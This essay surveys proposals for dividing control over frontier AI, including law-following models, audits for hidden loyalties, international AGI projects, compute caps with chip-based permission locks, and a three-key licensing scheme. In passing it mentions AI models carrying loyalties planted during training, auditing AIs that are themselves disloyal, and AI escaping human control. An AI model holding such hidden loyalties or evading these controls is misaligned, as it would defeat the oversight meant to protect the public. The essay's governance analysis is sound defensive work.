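Few Americans trust either the companies or the government to manage AI alone, and several proposals would divide control of it. Each would take one or more of six kinds of control away from whoever would otherwise hold them: the weights, the compute, the model's rules, its daily instructions, the law and the ability to seize the model. To judge a proposal, a reader needs to know who gives up what, who checks that they have, and how the arrangement could fail.

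### Two rules for a company that pulls ahead

One way to stop a single company from outgrowing all the others is to keep several companies level, but Cotra sees a conflict with safety. A company that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses to test its model and fix faults, while one with a six-month lead can spend some of that time on this work before anyone overtakes it. The conflict would be milder if AI always did what its controllers intended, but developers would still need to test what criminals could do with it.

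It would also be hard to keep companies precisely level. Suppose a regulator wants to hold two companies within 3.5 points of each other on Epoch AI's index, which today equals a three-month lead. If research ran ten times as fast, the regulator would have to limit the lead to about nine days, and nobody can measure a lead that finely.

Cotra prefers two other rules, both of which need a third party to verify compliance. Under the first, a company would have to offer for sale any model it uses internally. Executives would no longer be the only ones able to instruct the best system, because customers, rivals and the government would also have access to it. An inspector would have to check inside the company that the model on sale was the one its researchers were using. Even then, the company could charge a price nobody could pay, or run a million copies itself and leave customers enough compute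 for a thousand.

A strict version would also prevent companies from restricting dangerous models. Anthropic, for example, would have had to sell Claude Mythos Preview to anyone who asked, or stop using it. If the rule allowed sales only to approved buyers, whoever approved the buyers would have a good deal of power.

### An AI that obeys the law

Cotra's second rule would require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them otherwise. This would shift much of the power to set a model's rules from sponsors to lawmakers and judges. Forethought recommends something similar in its work on AI-enabled coups and explains why it would be hard to do well.

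Laws are often unclear, and in a constitutional crisis each side interprets them differently. Forethought considers three ways for an AI to settle such cases. It could work out what the people who wrote the law or rulebook intended, but writers with hidden intentions would then have enormous power. It could predict how a court or committee would rule. Soldiers today would ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but machines trained to defer completely would obey it, so the judges could stage a coup. Or the AI could decide for itself what the text reasonably means, but somebody might find a loophole that no one had foreseen.

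A more promising variant has the AI predict what the committee would say if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, though Forethought admits that this is poorly defined. Forethought's firmest advice is to test models extensively on strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

A would-be ruler can also change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested many Communist deputies, and stormtroopers crowded the building during the vote. A law-following AI would have had to decide whether an act passed this way was valid. If it had accepted the act, it would have served the dictatorship from then on. Law-following is therefore a much better defence against a sudden coup than against a leader who first wins control of the legislature.

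Forethought suggests some safeguards on armed machines that don't depend on the machines interpreting the law correctly. It tentatively proposes banning autonomous weapons from firing on people in their own country, so that only human soldiers could put down a revolt. It also suggests a human-controlled off-switch that works even if the machine's neural network has learned the wrong behavior.

### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

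Forethought's other remedies divide control within companies and governments. The table sets out the main ones.

| Remedy | What it moves, and to whom | Who checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use, in training and in contracts | Power over the model's rules, from one leader to several parties | Independent testers; reviewers who read the logs | Steps that look lawful one by one add up to a coup |
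| Audits for hidden loyalties | Knowledge of how the model was made, from the developer to auditors | Auditors who can see the model, its training data and the code | The auditors' own AI is too weak, or is disloyal too |
| Shared access | Use of the best systems, from a few leaders to legislators of all major parties, auditors and staff | Several bodies that see who uses what | Everyone has the same model, but one party has far more compute |
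| Several suppliers | The army's dependence, from one company to many | Procurement officials | Every supplier uses the same company's AI to design its machines |

How widely to share an AI ability depends on which ability it is. Forethought would make strategic and political advice public where possible. Hacking ability would go first to the people who defend critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee weapons research, but few people would have access to it.

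One simple security measure is for a company to compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training and store it in several places. If the fingerprint later changes, somebody has altered the model. This check can't reveal a loyalty that somebody planted during training, so Forethought also wants different teams to control different stages of development and several people to review the code. The protections have to hold against the company's most senior executives, who are the most likely culprits and can normally overrule the security staff.

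A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that removing some of them requires another party's consent, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this only in part, because the department could buy from other suppliers. Having several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company but also lets the state look for the company with the loosest rules. A law that set the same minimum terms for every supplier would remove most of the conflict between these two effects.

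### A company, a country or a coalition

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses who should run the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that a large intelligence explosion could turn that project into a de facto world government. It favors a government project over a private one, because corporate boards have never had to govern political power and a chief executive might ignore the board. It also favors a project run by several governments over one run by a single government, because the others could resist if a member turned authoritarian. Both preferences are tentative, and they concern only what becomes more desirable if the world-government scenario is a serious possibility.

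The members would be democracies. A survey in 24 countries found that 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join such a project. The note also argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people adds far more moral diversity than then expanding the coalition to all eight billion. That is arithmetically true, but it is a weak answer to the people left out, who would have no vote on what might become their government.

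Each country would have a fixed number of votes, weighted so that small states didn't have far more votes per person than large ones. The number would be fixed because, after AGI, a country might be able to create digital citizens very quickly, and under one person, one vote it could outvote everybody else by copying them. The arrangement would be temporary. The note's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in 1964 under interim rules and replaced them in 1973.

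Members would check one another, but the country that hosted the data centres could still seize them. Countries outside the coalition would receive benefits and assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. But if the coalition gained a decisive lead, nobody could make it honour either commitment, so outsiders would have a strong reason to try sabotage before then. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* still tentatively ranks such a project above regulated private companies and a United Nations project. It argues that the UN version would probably be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council.

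### Selling the world a share

Nick Bostrom would leave AI development to companies and spread their ownership. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he describes a model in which people and governments everywhere could buy shares in one or more AI companies. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or impose special taxes. Foreign rivals would then have a reason to invest in the leading project instead of racing or attacking it, and rich and powerful people at home would have a reason to defend its property rights.

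Bostrom argues that ownership by shareholders around the world would be more equal than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. If Americans shared a national project equally and everybody else had nothing, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For world share ownership he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is small, and the coefficient measures stakes more than control. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If a company issued a billion ordinary shares and a million special shares, the special shares would earn only 0.1 per cent of the profits but carry half the votes.

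His model also protects sponsors from the government most able to restrain them. The harder it is for a state to seize an AI company, the more plausible Developer control becomes. To offset this, Bostrom proposes close oversight, perhaps through government representatives inside the company, because ordinary regulation may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. To stop the host government from breaking its promises, he suggests placing data centres in several countries, or installing a switch that could disable critical hardware remotely if enough of the parties agreed. Bostrom holds the proposal without great conviction and calls the present situation an imperfect version of it.

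Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought that situation somewhat closer to the ideal, since the public can now buy shares in a leading developer. But foreign shareholders might have little control, as the US government had shown in June when it barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic.

### An inspectorate for superintelligence

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, proposes an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Any project above a certain level of ability or compute would face inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment, while less capable models would be exempt. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries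 could then enforce them.

Governments have not built anything like it. In 2024 a UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel, help for poorer countries and better coordination. Bostrom considers these proposals far short of meaningful control over AGI. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, but its role is to assess evidence, and it has no right to enter data centres. The European Commission comes closest, because 27 countries have given it the power to test models and bar them from their shared market.

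OpenAI has shifted its emphasis toward national rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company planned to ask Washington for mandatory evaluations, and that an executive said no single laboratory should make such decisions alone. The article suggests that large companies may like this kind of rule partly because it keeps out competitors. Both motives could be real, so the details of the rule matter more than OpenAI's sincerity, especially who chooses the evaluators and whether a small company can afford the evaluations.

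### Agreeing to stop

A reader of Cotra's essay asked whether it would be better if AI never matched human AI researchers. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose preparing for that choice in two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide. If they later agreed that the danger was too great, they would use it to halt that work, perhaps for decades.

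The main motive for the switch is fear of AI that escapes human control, but companies and states would also lose the final say over their largest computers to whoever held it. Barnett and Scher leave open whether that should be the United States, the Security Council or a coalition, and they list illegitimate use of the switch among the problems to solve. They favour the halt, and in their own judgement it carries a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war. But they rate the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium, so even they don't consider the halt safe from a would-be ruler.

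Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) has more detail on enforcement. Its main limits apply to compute, counted in single arithmetic operations. No model's output could depend on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, and no model could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. As of March 2025, nobody had used as many as 10²⁷ operations to train a model. Developers of the most dangerous systems would be liable for harm even if nobody proved negligence, and would need licences based on evidence of safety.

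Governments could use the chips to check that the limits are being followed. An AI chip can sign messages with a secret key stored on it. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose signed reply comes back within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip could also require new permission each time it completes a fixed amount of work, so that withholding permission would switch the model off. Aguirre notes that the permission could require signatures from several independent authorities. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so this wouldn't require surveillance of the whole public.

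The limit would weaken as programmers learned to do more with less compute. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same applied to the strongest models, after five years a given amount of compute could do what once took about 98 times as much (2.5⁵). To keep the same limit on ability, governments would have to cut the cap to about 1 per cent of its original level, and it would then cover much smaller groups of chips.

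Barnett and Scher cite the treaty against biological weapons and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as imperfect precedents. The Soviet Union signed the weapons treaty and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspectors to find. The Montreal Protocol worked well, but industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals. A country that expects a rival to build superintelligence has no substitute for it, so a halt would probably need inspections from the start.

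### What the United States has built instead

By late 2026 none of these proposals had become American law, but the government had taken control of some releases. The June order provides for a voluntary review before a company gives a model to "trusted partners", and it disclaims any mandatory licence. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the controls removed the models from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July officials allowed a wide release.

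The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its description of a licensing system that is voluntary only in name. The sequence also partly answers one of Barnett and Scher's questions, whether a president could halt AI development tomorrow. A president can evidently stop a public release within days. Whether a president could also stop the company's own researchers from using the model is a separate question, and the June order doesn't restrict that use.

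This arrangement moves control over release from the company to the executive branch without dividing it. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the order covers and decides which models meet it (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, reports in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that officials completed the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October. That month, two senators asked how much the industry had influenced it (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). Large companies had meanwhile read the framework, but most open-source developers had not (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

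The plan's review would not cover some cheaper open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). If those models stay a few months behind the closed ones, the abilities the government reviews in closed models will soon reach the public through them.

Critics have suggested ways to divide this new power. The Federation would use federally funded research centres as outside assessors, since they don't depend on developers' money, and have the government's standards institute publish the criteria for trusted partners. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress whenever the executive restricts a model. It describes two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at some of these measures.

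### Three keys for the strongest systems

The strongest AI systems could be allowed to run only with the joint approval of the company that built them, the legislature and a court. Like the three scenarios, this proposal needs details before anyone can test it. In one version, nobody in the United States may use a model above a stated level of ability, inside or outside a company, without a licence. The company applies for the licence, a legislative committee with equal numbers from both main parties grants it, and a court confirms that the uses it lists are lawful. The licence lasts six months, and any of the three can suspend it immediately. The arrangement has failed if somebody uses such a model for a purpose that any of the three refused.

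Novelists seldom write about licensing committees, so the proposal has to be judged by real precedents, and those are worrying. America's secret surveillance court approved more than 33,000 government requests between 1979 and 2012 and refused about a dozen, although officials sometimes changed or withdrew a request before the court ruled. Its judges normally heard only the government's side. A court for AI would need its own experts and a lawyer whose job was to argue against each licence. The control of American nuclear weapons is another worrying precedent. Two officers have to act together to carry out a launch, but the president alone can order one, and Congress has never gained a formal role in the decision.

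According to Just Security, the courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no basis in statute, so Congress would have to pass a law. The president would have to sign a law giving up the control over releases that the executive gained in 2026, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override a veto. Companies might then challenge the law as a restriction on speech. Such a system is possible, especially after a serious accident, but it is unlikely to come about quickly.

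The speed of research would also be a problem once the law was in force. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a decision that took 30 days would hold a company back by 300 days of progress at today's pace. Companies would ask for broad licences that covered many future models, and competition from a country with no such law would strengthen their case. The committee could soon be approving systems it hadn't examined.

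The arrangement can last only if different groups continue to hold the keys. But one party could win the legislature and the presidency, appoint friendly judges and rewrite the rule that gives the opposition half the committee. An emergency clause is also dangerous because a leader can declare an emergency and renew it for years.

If this arrangement lasted, it would be better to live under than control by a company or a president alone. Citizens could vote out one of the keyholders and argue their case before another. People abroad would have no key, and useful systems would sometimes wait months for approval. Letting any one keyholder suspend a licence would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also let one company or committee threaten to switch off a system that hospitals or the army relied on. For such systems, the law might require two of the three keyholders to agree before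 a shutdown.

The proposal is weakest where someone can use the system without the keyholders' approval. In an invented example, three keyholders each wrongly approve a dangerous use 20 per cent of the time, independently of one another, so all three approve it 0.8 per cent of the time. But if 10 per cent of dangerous uses never reach the keyholders, about 10.7 per cent go ahead. Adding a fourth keyholder lowers that only to 10.1 per cent, while halving the share that bypasses review lowers it to 5.8 per cent. Supporters would therefore do better to focus on inspecting companies' internal use than on adding approvals.

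The executive could bypass the keyholders too. It commands the police who enforce a court's orders, and it could seize the data centres and run the model itself. Chips that need signatures from all three keyholders would make this much harder, because soldiers who captured the building would still lack the keys. But most existing chips don't have such a lock, and the designers of new chips might keep a way around it. A serious version of the proposal would have to give the legislature and the court their own engineers, with the right to inspect the chips and the company's internal systems.
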